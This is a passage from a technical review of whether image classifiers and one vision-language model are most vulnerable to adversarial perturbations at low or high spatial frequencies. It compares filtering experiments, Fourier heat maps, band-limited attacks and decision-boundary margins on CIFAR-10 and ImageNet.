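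On the ground surfaces, a ResNet-50 averaged 69% accuracy over six training configurations. Removing only the lowest-frequency component, the average level of each colour channel, raised this to 76%. A Bayes-optimal classifier can never gain from losing a feature, because it could already ignore that feature. These networks were therefore far from the optimal weighting, and they relied too much on coarse information, which is the opposite of what the Gaussian account requires.

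On CIFAR-10, by contrast, removing low frequencies before training raised accuracy by only 0.6%. To measure which frequencies a network trained on unfiltered pictures uses, Şirin and colleagues removed one narrow band at a time from the test pictures and recorded the drop in accuracy. This keeps each picture close to the training data, although neighbouring bands may make up for the missing one. The lowest 22 of the 63 bands contributed about equally, and nearly all of the accuracy came from the lower half of the spectrum. The 22nd band lies between about 7 and 10 cycles, depending on the direction of the stripes, so the network uses moderately fine detail but gets little from the finest.

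Şirin and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which removing frequencies above 4.25 cycles from only the test pictures reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy by up to 24%. When Şirin and colleagues removed high frequencies from both the training and test pictures, accuracy barely changed until most of the spectrum was gone. Networks can evidently use high-frequency detail even when they could learn to classify almost as accurately without it.

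### Measurements on current networks

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and relate the patches to one another, whereas convolutional networks slide small filters across the image. Şirin and colleagues found that transformers relied more on low frequencies than convolutional networks did. On images of fabrics, removing the lowest frequency band immediately shifted a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, towards finer detail, but a small transformer continued to rely on the lowest remaining frequencies.

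They also tested large pretrained models on the ground surfaces, training only a final linear layer. For CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text, removing any one of the four lowest bands from the test images reduced accuracy by 8 to 15%. For DINOv2 and DINOv3, which were trained on images without text, the largest drops were about 6% and 3%.

*Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (2025) scores how well networks hold up on filtered ImageNet pictures, relative to their performance on the originals:

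| Network | Fine detail only (high-pass) | Coarse structure only (low-pass) |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L (convolutional) | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| ViT-L16 (large transformer) | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| ViT-S16 (small transformer) | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| CLIP ViT-L14 (transformer) | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The networks perform similarly on coarse structure but differ a lot on fine detail. The small transformer does badly without low frequencies, but CLIP's transformer does almost as well as the convolutional network, so the difference depends on training data and model size as well as architecture.

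Blurring affects CLIP's answers as well as its accuracy. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred test pictures for a large CLIP model trained on sharp ones. Their best blur halves the amplitude of waves at about 17 cycles and nearly removes those above 40. With this blur, the model more often made errors on the same pictures as people did. A score for this agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.28 to 0.37. Blurring also made the model more likely to classify an object by its shape when its shape and texture suggested different classes. So fine detail in whole pictures was making the model's answers less like people's.

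Networks can recognize some classes from a small part of the spectrum. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, searched for the 5% of frequencies that best preserved a network's answers for each class, in both convolutional networks and transformers. A ResNet-18 recognized 66% of unfiltered pictures of window screens, but 94% when the pictures contained only the selected frequencies. This measure ignores false positives, so a network that labeled most pictures filtered this way as window screens would also score well. The selected frequencies are not necessarily high. Classes with strong frequency shortcuts were more robust than others to a simple one-step attack, so relying on a narrow set of frequencies does not in itself make a network vulnerable.

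In *Beyond Compression*, Kitessa and Zhao (2026) used linear regression on the internal features of CLIP and DINOv2 to predict how an image's energy was divided among 12 frequency bands. For every band, the middle layers gave better predictions than the output. A classifier would need such information if classes differed in how much fine detail they have. The networks' features evidently contain something like it, but the experiment did not test whether the networks' labels depend on it.

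### Information and sensitivity

Filtering experiments measure how much accuracy depends on a band, whereas an adversary exploits how strongly the output responds to a small change in that band. In the two-feature example, setting either x₁ or x₂ to zero reduces accuracy from 92% to 84%. By this measure, the classifier relies equally on both features, although x₂ has ten times the weight of x₁.

The same can happen across a whole spectrum. Under the 1/f² law, fine waves can get the largest weights even when they are less informative than coarse ones. The CIFAR-10 results of Şirin and colleagues are therefore compatible with the Gaussian account, even though the finest detail contributes little.

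Adding noise to a frequency band comes closer to measuring the weights. For a linear classifier, noise of a given total power disturbs the score in proportion to the typical size of the weights in that band, regardless of how informative the band is. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) added noise in bands one octave wide to low-contrast greyscale ImageNet pictures, and measured how much noise was needed to reduce accuracy to 50%. Noise disturbed 14 human volunteers only within a range about one octave wide, around 28 to 56 cycles per image. For 76 networks, the range extended above and below the human one and was 2.3 to 6 octaves wide, with a vision transformer at the narrow end.

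So networks are sensitive to both fine detail and coarse patterns that people disregard. Subramanian and colleagues describe the networks' range as centred on low frequencies, whereas a Gaussian classifier with larger weights on fine detail would be most sensitive to the highest frequencies. However, their noise was strong enough to hide objects, and a network may respond differently to tiny changes. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, instead infer a network's sensitivity from adversarial perturbations. They reason that an attack limited in size will concentrate on the frequencies where the network responds most.

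## Which frequencies do adversarial perturbations occupy?

Adversarial perturbations occupy a range of frequencies that varies with the training dataset. Standard networks trained on CIFAR-10 are most vulnerable to changes in fine detail, as the Gaussian account predicts, but networks trained on ImageNet and several other datasets are at least as vulnerable to coarse and medium-scale changes as to fine ones. Papers on this question often seem to contradict each other because they measure different things, or measure the same thing against different baselines.

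### Three measurements

Researchers have studied this question in three ways. The first is to run an attack without restricting its frequencies and compute the spectrum of the resulting perturbation. The second is to add noise along one Fourier wave at a time and record the network's error rate for each, which gives a Fourier heat map. The third is to restrict an attack to one frequency band and record how often it succeeds.

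For a linear classifier, the direction of the strongest l2 attack, the sensitivity to noise in each feature, and the size of an attack confined to one feature all depend on the weights. In the two-feature example, where x₂ has ten times the weight of x₁, the strongest l2 attack changes x₂ ten times as much as x₁. Noise of a given size shifts the score ten times as much in x₂ as in x₁, and an attack confined to x₂ needs a tenth of the change required in x₁.

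An attack can combine the waves in a frequency band, and its strength depends on the square root of the sum of their squared weights. If all the weights are equal, an attack on a band with four times as many waves needs a perturbation only half as long. Each octave has about four times as many waves as the one below, so attacks on the highest octave have an advantage even when the classifier does not favor fine detail. A fair comparison therefore requires bands with the same number of waves.

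In a deep network, the measurements can disagree. The most damaging direction differs from image to image, and a network may respond differently to small and large changes. The spectrum of an attack that can use any frequency shows which ones it used, but others might have worked nearly as well. A heat map shows the response to single waves, whereas an adversary can combine thousands. A band-limited attack comes closest to measuring a band's margin, the smallest perturbation within those frequencies that changes the network's prediction. But with a fixed limit on perturbation size, it shows only whether the margin is smaller than that limit.

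### The Fourier heat map

Yin and colleagues made their heat maps as follows:

1. Take a wave with a given number of cycles across and down the picture, scaled to length 1.
2. Multiply it by a fixed length v and a random sign, and add it to each colour channel of a test picture.
3. Repeat this for many pictures and record the network's error rate.
4. Do the same for every wave, and plot the error rates on a grid with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

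A standard Wide ResNet, a convolutional network with 28 wide layers, had a high error rate at all but the lowest frequencies when tested on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with v = 4.

This noise is much larger than a typical adversarial perturbation. A wave with an L2 norm of 4 in each colour channel changes pixel values by about 0.125 on average, or 32 of the 255 brightness steps, which is easy to see. Noise along a single wave has to be large because it uses only one direction. If a linear classifier had equal weights in all 3,072 directions of a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation using all of them would shift the score 55 times as much as one with the same norm along a single direction.

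The CIFAR-10 map fits the Gaussian account but is weak evidence for it. Under the 1/f² law, with the pixel variation assumed earlier, a change of 4 is about three standard deviations along a wave with one cycle and more than 40 along a wave with 16 cycles. Some training images differ by nearly this much in their coarsest structure, but none do in their finest detail, so any classifier that performs poorly on unfamiliar inputs could produce a similar map. The error rate also cannot rise much above the rate for random guessing, so where it is already near this limit, the map cannot show whether sensitivity keeps growing with frequency.

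Yin and colleagues got a similar result for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with v = 15.7, and some waves reduced its accuracy to below 30%. However, their ImageNet map shows only waves with up to 31 of the possible 112 cycles along each axis, which is about 8% of the waves and excludes the highest frequencies.

Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, had already mapped sensitivity across the full range of frequencies for ImageNet. They measured how often adding a wave to an image changed the network's answer, whether or not the original answer was right. The networks were most sensitive to low and middle frequencies and relatively robust to the highest ones. This is consistent with the map by Yin and colleagues, which covers only frequencies that count as low or middle in a 224-pixel image.

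Adding a single wave to images can change many of a network's predictions. Tsuzuku and Sato added the same wave to all ImageNet images, changing no pixel value by more than 10/255. This changed 35 to 50% of the predictions of four networks, while random noise with the same limit changed 8 to 12%. On CIFAR-10, the most effective wave for each network changed 51 to 82% of predictions, compared with 5 to 8% for random noise.

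Tsuzuku and Sato explain this through the structure of convolutional networks. A convolution applies the same filter everywhere in the image, so it turns a wave into the same wave with a different strength. A stack of convolutional layers with no nonlinear steps is therefore most sensitive to a single wave, with some mix of colours. This argument does not involve the variance of the images, so sensitivity to waves is not in itself evidence for the Gaussian mechanism.

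### The spectrum of an unconstrained attack

Yin and colleagues also attacked the standard CIFAR-10 network with projected gradient descent (PGD), which raises the network's loss in many small steps while keeping the perturbation within a budget. They averaged the Fourier amplitudes of the perturbations that caused a mistake. The amplitude was about the same at every frequency. Natural images have most of their amplitude at low frequencies, so the perturbations were high-frequency relative to natural images but evenly spread in absolute terms. (After adversarial training, the perturbations had a spectrum more like that of natural images.)

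The table compares an evenly spread perturbation with images that follow the 1/f² law, for a 32-pixel picture. Amplitudes are relative to those in the lowest octave.

| Cycles | Amplitude per wave | Amplitude per wave, relative to the image's | Share of the perturbation's squared length | Share of image variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1 | 1 | 1% | 25% |
| 2–4 | 1 | 2 | 5% | 25% |
| 4–8 | 1 | 4 | 19% | 25% |
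| 8–16 | 1 | 8 | 75% | 25% |

How this perturbation is distributed across frequencies depends on the measure. It is spread evenly across individual waves, but its amplitude divided by that of the image rises steeply with frequency. Adding up the energy in each octave shows that most of it is fine detail.

The amplitude per wave is the most useful measure for testing the Gaussian account, because the strongest l2 attack on a linear classifier is proportional to its weights. Under the 1/f² law, an even spectrum corresponds to a = 2, where the class signal shrinks as fast as the variance. With a = 1, the perturbation's amplitude would be 16 times as large at 16 cycles as at one cycle, but Yin and colleagues found no such increase.

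This estimate of a is rough, partly because the spectrum also depends on how the attack constructs the perturbation. Yin and colleagues warn that the statistics of perturbations are not well defined for this reason. Under an l∞ budget, for example, attacks typically raise or lower each pixel value by a fixed step, using only the sign of the gradient. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, point out that this moves some low-frequency information into high frequencies. Taking the sign of a smooth wave turns it into a square wave, which has 19% of its energy at three, five, seven and higher odd multiples of the original frequency. An l∞ perturbation can therefore contain more fine detail than the network's sensitivity would suggest.

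Later papers still use different baselines. In *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025) attacked several networks on 512 ImageNet pictures and measured damage as the percentage change in the amplitude of each wave. They found that damage increased with frequency across almost the whole range. By this measure, a perturbation does more damage at high frequencies whenever its amplitude falls more slowly with frequency than the image's, or does not fall at all. For example, a perturbation whose amplitude falls as 1/√f is four times weaker at 16 cycles than at one cycle, but four times stronger relative to an image whose power follows the 1/f² law.

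Pei and colleagues found the same trend in the phase of the waves, which determines where the stripes fall. They did not divide the phase changes by anything, but these changes still depend on the image's amplitude. A small perturbation shifts a wave's phase by roughly the ratio of the perturbation's amplitude to the image's at that frequency, so the shift is largest where the image has little amplitude. Their result is therefore compatible with ImageNet networks being most sensitive to low and middle frequencies.

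*Towards a Novel Perspective* used yet another measure.

*Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) splits images into low- and high-frequency parts, splits those parts again, and compares each resulting part before and after an attack. On ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the parts that changed direction most were in the middle frequencies, specifically the higher-frequency portions of the low-frequency half.

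Comparing perturbations with the network's frequency sensitivity gives more consistent results. Tsuzuku and Sato found that the perturbations from a one-step attack were concentrated almost entirely at the frequencies where their heat maps showed high sensitivity, and that these frequencies differed between datasets and architectures. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) reports the same match. It also found that when training made networks sensitive mainly to middle frequencies, the perturbations moved to middle frequencies too. So the spectrum of a perturbation depends on the network under attack.

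### Attacks confined to a band

Maiya and colleagues adapted PGD to attack one frequency at a time. At each step, they calculated the gradient of the loss, wrote it as a sum of cosine waves, and set all the waves to zero except those at the chosen frequency. They then converted the result back into pixels and used it to update the perturbation. The l∞ attack used only the sign of each pixel's value in this update, so its perturbations were not strictly confined to the chosen frequency. They numbered the frequencies from 0 for the coarsest to 63 for the finest. The l∞ budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet, a smaller dataset of 64×64-pixel images.

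For a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks succeeded more often than low-frequency ones, as the Gaussian account predicts. The outputs of the networks trained on Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet instead responded most to perturbations at low and middle frequencies, even without adversarial training.

Maiya and colleagues found a similar contrast when they removed frequencies from the training pictures and tested the networks on whole pictures. Removing 90% of the frequencies from 0 to 15 had very different effects on accuracy:

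| Dataset | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | about 2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | about 10% |
| ImageNet | about 35% |

Removing nearly all of the highest frequencies (48 to 63) made little or no difference, except on CIFAR-10. These figures measure how much the networks need each band to learn the task, not how easily an adversary can exploit that band. But they suggest that a CIFAR-10 network, unlike an ImageNet network, can get most of what it needs from finer detail.

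Maiya and colleagues tested whether picture size could explain the contrast between datasets. Waves with 16 cycles are among the finest in a CIFAR-10 picture but fairly coarse in an ImageNet picture, so a network that was most sensitive to 10 to 20 cycles would seem to have a high-frequency weakness on CIFAR-10 and a low-frequency weakness on ImageNet. They shrank the ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet pictures, trained new networks on them, and report similar behaviour at the smaller sizes. The pattern also held for VGG-16, an older convolutional design, and under an l2 budget.

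Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, attacked standard ResNet-18 networks with PGD, split the perturbations into low- and high-frequency parts, and added each part separately to the original images. Their low and high filters kept the same number of frequencies, so neither part had the advantage of covering more of them. The high-frequency part did more harm on CIFAR-10, but the low-frequency part did more on Tiny ImageNet and on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes instead of 10.

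Even on CIFAR-10, the low-frequency part did substantial harm. As the researchers widened either filter, accuracy on both CIFAR datasets fell almost to zero. Their heat maps also showed that both CIFAR networks were sensitive to low and high frequencies.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, seem to disagree about Tiny ImageNet. They removed high frequencies from whole adversarial examples, both picture and perturbation. When only the lowest frequencies remained, convolutional networks were nearly as accurate on adversarial pictures as on the originals in all three datasets. A gap appeared only as higher frequencies were restored. They concluded that middle and high frequencies cause the errors in convolutional networks, while low and middle frequencies cause them in transformers.

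However, blurring the picture itself lowers accuracy, which leaves less for the perturbation to reduce. Huang and colleagues' Tiny ImageNet network labelled 60% of unfiltered pictures correctly, but 18% when a filter kept only frequencies up to about 16 cycles, and 3% when it kept only those up to about 8. A small gap at low frequencies may therefore mean only that the network was already failing. Filtering the perturbation alone, as Huang and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

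Both filtering experiments have a further limitation. The low-frequency part of an unconstrained attack is not the strongest possible low-frequency attack, because it was not optimized to work on its own. Measuring how vulnerable the network is within a frequency band requires an attack optimized within that band.

### Vision-language models

In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (February 2026), Wani, Suglia and colleagues ran band-limited attacks on Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model (two billion parameters) that answers questions about pictures in text. They used 400 multiple-choice questions from the SEED-Bench benchmark and an l∞ budget of 8/255. After each attack step, they removed the part of the perturbation outside the chosen frequency band.

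| Attack | Attack success rate | Prediction flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| All frequencies | 81.25% | 95.25% |
| Low frequencies only | 79.00% | 95.50% |
| High frequencies only | 82.25% | 94.75% |

The paper does not formally define the two rates. The flip rate is evidently the share of questions on which the attack changed the model's answer. The success rate probably counts wrong answers after the attack, which would explain why it is lower. The model answered about 62% of SEED-Bench questions correctly before the attack, so some of the changed answers would have gone from wrong to right.

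The model is about equally vulnerable to perturbations in the low and high bands by either measure. The success rates differ by 13 questions out of 400, which could easily be chance, and the flip rates differ slightly in the other direction. But with flip rates near 95%, the perturbation budget was large enough to flip most answers in either band. The model could still have a much smaller margin in one band than in the other, and only a test with smaller budgets would show this.

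Random noise also changed about half of the model's answers, whichever frequency band the noise was in. In a separate test by Wani and colleagues on 100 pictures from another dataset, Gaussian noise changed only 2.9% of answers. Differences in noise strength may explain some of this gap, but the frequency tests may also have been unusually sensitive to any change.

Testing narrower frequency bands can show differences that two broad bands miss. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) first measured which frequencies two InternVL3 models detected best at low contrast, then added noise in one band at a time. Accuracy fell most when the noise was at the frequencies the models detected best. The paper calls this noise adversarial, but it is random noise limited to a band, so the test resembles a heat-map measurement more than an attack.

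### Are adversarial perturbations a high-frequency phenomenon?

Adversarial perturbations are largely high-frequency for standard convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Attacks on single high frequencies succeed more often than attacks on single low ones, and when a perturbation is free to use any frequency, its high-frequency part does more harm than an equally large set of low frequencies. Low-frequency perturbations can still cause many mistakes in these networks. On CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, the evidence points to low and middle frequencies. The one vision-language model tested was vulnerable in both halves of the spectrum.

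This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the Gaussian account, in which low variance alone determines where networks are fragile. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same collection of tiny images, so they should have similar power spectra and similar low-variance directions. In the Gaussian model, only a difference in class signal could then make one classifier weaker at high frequencies and the other weaker at low ones. Yet one might expect fine detail to matter more on CIFAR-100, because its classes include several kinds of tree.

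ImageNet poses a similar problem. An optimal linear classifier would be most sensitive to the finest detail unless the class signal fell even faster than the variance with increasing frequency. The signal may well fall that fast, since high frequencies added little accuracy in the filtering experiment by Yin and colleagues. Alternatively, the finest detail may carry enough signal to justify large weights, and standard training may not produce them.

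## Is the decision boundary closest where image variance is lowest?

In the standard convolutional networks that researchers have measured on ImageNet and MNIST, the decision boundary is closest at low frequencies, where images vary most. In those measured on CIFAR-10, it is about equally close at all frequencies. Changing the training images moves these boundaries, but low variance alone does not bring them closer.

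### What the Gaussian model predicts

For a linear classifier with score wᵀx, the distance to the boundary is the size of the score divided by the length of w. If an adversary may change x only within one frequency band, only the part of w in that band counts. The margin in the band is therefore

margin = |wᵀx| / ‖w_band‖,

where w_band is w with all weights outside the band set to zero. The numerator is the same for every band, so the ratio between two margins depends only on the weights.

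If variance falls as f^−2 and the class signal falls as f^−a, the Gaussian weights are proportional to f^(2−a). In narrow bands with equal numbers of waves, the margin is proportional to f^(a−2). The margin shrinks with frequency if a < 2, stays constant if a = 2, and grows if a > 2.

The table compares a block of the finest waves with an equally large block of the coarsest ones. The blocks match those in the main experiment below. For CIFAR-10, the coarse block contains waves with up to 3.5 cycles in each direction, and the fine block those with 12 to 15.5. For ImageNet, the ranges are 0 to 7.5 and 104 to 111.5 cycles. (The calculation leaves out uniform brightness, to which the 1/f² law does not apply.)

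| a | Finest margin ÷ coarsest margin, CIFAR-10 | Finest margin ÷ coarsest margin, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 50 |

At a = 1, where the Gaussian account is best supported, the decision boundary of an ImageNet classifier should be about 25 times closer in the finest block than in the coarsest.

The margin within a single band is larger than the overall margin, where all frequencies are allowed, because an adversary can then combine bands. For a linear classifier, the values of 1/margin² for separate bands sum to 1/margin² for the overall margin. If each of the 16 non-overlapping frequency blocks of a CIFAR-10 image had a margin of 2, the overall margin would be 0.5.

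### Margins along the spectrum

Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, measured the margins of deep networks within blocks of discrete cosine waves. They arranged the waves in a grid, from the coarsest at the top left to the finest at the bottom right, and took square blocks along the diagonal. The blocks were 8 waves wide for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 16 for ImageNet. All blocks within a dataset were the same size, so block size could not bias the comparison.

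The researchers ran DeepFool on each test image once per block, confining the perturbation to that block. DeepFool treats the network as linear near the image, moves to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats this until the label changes. The resulting distance is an estimate, since a shorter perturbation might exist. They let pixel values go below 0 or above 1 because they wanted to measure distances, not produce valid images.

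On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 had small margins in the coarse blocks and much larger ones in the fine blocks. LeNet, a small early convolutional network, showed the same trend on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, a DenseNet-121 had nearly uniform margins across blocks. The other convolutional networks tested on each dataset showed similar patterns, as did blocks away from the diagonal.

The ImageNet result is the opposite of the prediction for a = 1. A Gaussian classifier would produce it only if a were above 2, so that the class signal fell faster than the variance. On CIFAR-10, uniform margins correspond to a ≈ 2, which the attacks of Yin and colleagues also suggested.

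These margins come from convolutional networks. Margins may vary differently with frequency in transformers, since Chen and colleagues traced the errors of three transformers on CIFAR-10 mainly to low and middle frequencies.

The measured margins also depend on which directions are tested. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a fully connected network on 100-dimensional synthetic data in which only one direction differed between the classes. The median margin was 2.5 along that direction and 102 within three random directions perpendicular to it. Within three directions chosen at random from the whole space, it was 28, because these overlapped slightly with the informative one. On real images, the differences between margins disappeared when they replaced cosine waves with random directions. The directions to which the networks are most sensitive therefore align at least partly with frequency,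 but a better-matched set of directions might show larger differences in margin.

The synthetic data varied most along the informative direction when the classes were pooled, but did not vary along it within any class. The Gaussian rule divides by the within-class variance, so this example is compatible with the Gaussian account. It also shows that the boundary can be closest where the dataset as a whole varies most.

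### Heat maps and gradients

The heat map by Yin and colleagues seems to contradict these margins, because it shows that a standard ImageNet network is sensitive to noise at all but the lowest frequencies. But the map stops at 31 cycles, so it covers only about the first four of the 14 ImageNet frequency blocks.

The lowest frequencies look safe in the heat map, although the coarsest block has a small margin. The heat map shows the effect of one wave at a time, but that block contains 256 waves per colour channel, and an adversary can combine the ones the network is sensitive to.

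*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* reports that standard networks on CIFAR-10 are most sensitive to high frequencies, which seems at odds with uniform margins. Its measure uses the gradient of the loss to find the effect of a tiny change along each wave, then sums the squared effects over rings of roughly equal frequency. Higher-frequency rings contain more waves, so a network equally sensitive to every wave would appear most sensitive to high frequencies.

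On ImageNet, total sensitivity per ring peaks at middle frequencies, and for several networks it tapers off at high frequencies. The number of waves per ring keeps growing over most of this range, so sensitivity per wave must fall faster than the totals do. This agrees with the large margins in fine blocks. But a vision transformer was sensitive to both middle and high frequencies, and networks trained on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, were most sensitive to low frequencies.

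In the same paper, the networks were also tested on filtered images without retraining. On a 25-class subset of ImageNet, keeping only the waves within 37 cycles, less than a tenth of the total, reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 84.6% to 77.2%. On CIFAR-10, keeping only those within 11 cycles, more than a third of the total, reduced accuracy from 94.9% to 78.1%. Filtering changes the images a lot, but the difference between the two results fits the margins. The ImageNet network makes little use of the finest detail in its images, whereas the CIFAR-10 network depends on detail close to the resolution limit of its small images.

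### Swapping coarse and fine detail

Small margins at low frequencies could come from the network's design rather than from the images. To test this, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in each image and trained new networks on the results. They made the swap by calculating each image's cosine coefficients, flipping the coefficient grid horizontally and vertically, and converting it back into pixels.

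On MNIST and ImageNet, the margins largely flipped as well, so the boundary was now closest at high frequencies, though the new profile did not exactly mirror the old one. On CIFAR-10, the swap had little visible effect, as expected when margins are already nearly uniform.

This experiment shows that a convolutional network's decision boundary can lie close to the data along high frequencies when the useful information is there. But flipping moves the variance along with the useful information, so the experiment does not separate their effects. High frequencies have the most variance in the flipped images, so the boundary is again closest where the data vary most.

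The swap only rearranges coefficients, so it loses no information, and a Bayes-optimal classifier would be exactly as accurate on flipped pictures. The supplement to *Hold me tight!* gives the accuracies of the trained networks:

| Dataset and network | Original pictures | Flipped pictures |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 99.35% | 99.34% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 93.03% | 91.19% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.15% | 68.12% |

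The researchers stopped training on flipped ImageNet after 68 of the planned 90 passes through the data, which may explain part of the eight-point drop. The rest of the drop and the imperfect mirroring of the margins suggest that the architecture also has some influence.

### Removing fine detail from the training pictures

In a second intervention, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed fine detail from the CIFAR-10 training pictures by keeping only the coarsest 16 by 16 cosine waves, a quarter of the total, which reach 7.5 cycles in each direction. A DenseNet-121 trained on these low-pass pictures became almost insensitive to high frequencies. Its median margin at those frequencies exceeded 55, the largest possible distance between two valid CIFAR-10 pictures. In the finest block, however, one picture in twenty had a margin of about 5 or less.

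Training a network on ordinary images and then for a few more epochs on low-pass filtered images gave a similar result. The decision boundary was no longer close in high-frequency directions, and the network still classified 90.8% of ordinary test images correctly.

The next table gives the accuracies of three kinds of network, each trained from scratch on either ordinary or low-pass pictures.

| Network | Trained on ordinary, tested on ordinary | Trained on ordinary, tested on low-pass | Trained on low-pass, tested on ordinary |
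|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 89.4% | 61.4% | 85.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.1% | 47.0% | 85.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.0% | 27.45% | 89.7% |

A DenseNet-121 trained on images without fine detail was only about three percentage points less accurate on unfiltered images than one trained on unfiltered images. But removing the same detail from the test images reduced the accuracy of the normally trained DenseNet-121 to 27.45%. This network was an extreme case, as the VGG-19 still classified most of the filtered images correctly.

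This fits the two-feature example, in which a feature that added little accuracy could still have a large weight. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, found further evidence that low-variance directions carry usable information. They projected images onto sets of directions that held only a tiny part of the variance, and networks could still classify the projected images accurately. This information may explain why margins grow towards high frequencies on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10.

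The low-pass experiment also shows that low variance alone does not bring the decision boundary close. The low-pass training images have neither variance nor class signal at high frequencies, and the margins are largest in those directions. If low variance were enough, the margins there would be the smallest. Similarly, the Gaussian classifier does not use x₂ when x₂ carries no signal.

Networks can lose and regain nearby decision boundaries in high-frequency directions as the training data change. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 on a mixture of low-pass images and images containing only the highest 16 by 16 block of frequencies. It classified 86.6% of the low-pass images and 57.3% of the high-frequency images correctly. After further training on low-pass images alone, its accuracy on the high-frequency images fell to 10%, which is chance level, and its high-frequency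 margins became very large. This training removed the nearby boundaries even though they had not harmed accuracy on low-pass images. Further training on the mixture restored both the boundaries and the accuracy.

### Informative directions that networks leave unused

A network can have large margins at high frequencies even when fine detail is informative. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the coarsest 14 by 14 waves from MNIST and trained a ResNet-18 on what remained. It reached 98.7% accuracy on test digits filtered in the same way, so the finer waves contain nearly all the information needed to recognize a digit. A ResNet-18 trained on ordinary digits had large margins at high frequencies and scored only 15.7% on the filtered digits, so it evidently made little use of this information.

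If the directions were independent, the Gaussian rule would give some weight to every informative one. When directions are correlated, the optimal weight on an informative one can be zero, as when the fine detail of a digit only repeats information already in its coarse strokes. This may be true of MNIST, because training on digits without fine detail did not reduce accuracy.

A synthetic experiment avoids this ambiguity. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues gave a fully connected network two ways to separate two classes in 100 dimensions:

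- Along the first direction, one class was at +ε and the other at −ε, with no spread within either class. A single flat boundary was enough to separate them.
- Along the second direction, groups from the two classes alternated every 10 units, so the network needed several boundaries.

The remaining 98 directions contained only noise. The Gaussian rule would rely on the first direction for any ε above zero, because each class has zero variance along it. When ε was below 0.2, the trained network almost ignored that direction and used the alternating pattern. Once ε exceeded 0.5, it abruptly switched to using only the first direction. All the networks classified every test point correctly, whether they used the first direction or the alternating pattern.

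The switch made the network more fragile, because a flat boundary between the two classes is only ε from the groups, while a boundary halfway between alternating groups is 5 units from each. The Gaussian account describes this trade-off, but the network made it only when the small feature was large enough. The researchers suggest that training tends to favor boundaries that keep each class's points in one connected region. If so, networks may leave some low-variance directions unused even when those directions predict the label perfectly.

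### A direct comparison of variance and sensitivity

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Structure Estimation under Label-Only Oracles via Spectral Sensitivity*, compared how sensitive networks are to each frequency with how much clean images vary at that frequency. They separated 1,000 ImageNet pictures into one brightness channel and two colour channels, divided each channel into small square blocks, and wrote each block as a sum of cosine waves. They added random noise to one wave at a time, in every block, and recorded the network's loss. The noise had the same overall size for every wave, so a higher loss means the network is more sensitive to that wave.

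The table gives the correlation between this sensitivity and the variation of the same wave across the blocks of clean pictures.

| Channel | ViT-B/32 (transformer) | ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained Wide ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| Colour, blue difference | 0.93 | 0.91 | −0.17 |
| Colour, red difference | 0.88 | 0.96 | −0.41 |

A Gaussian classifier with larger weights on low-variance waves would produce negative correlations. For the two standard networks, five of the six correlations are strongly positive, so these networks are most sensitive to the waves that vary most. The exception is the brightness channel of the ResNet-50, where the correlation is indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.80), although Liu and colleagues describe the correlation as strong for both networks. This exception matters because noise in the brightness channel raised the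 loss much more than noise in the colour channels did.

Colour differences vary much less than brightness in natural images, yet all three networks were less sensitive to them than to brightness. This is evidence against a simple link between low variance and high sensitivity. In the Gaussian model, it would happen only if colour carried very little class signal.

These correlations describe the average loss under random noise, not the distance to the boundary. An adversary could cause a much greater loss by choosing the sign and size of each change. A wave within a small block also differs from a wave across the whole image. For example, noise in the lowest block frequency makes each block lighter or darker independently of its neighbours, which creates sharp edges between blocks. A few coarse waves vary much more than the rest, so they can largely determine a correlation even if sensitivity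 follows a different pattern among the finer waves.

### Many close directions at once

In a linear classifier with two classes, only movement along the weight vector w can change an image's label. If an adversary cannot move the image along w, no perturbation of any size will change the label. With ten classes, there are at most nine independent directions that matter, because the label depends only on the nine differences between the correct class's weight vector and those of the other classes.

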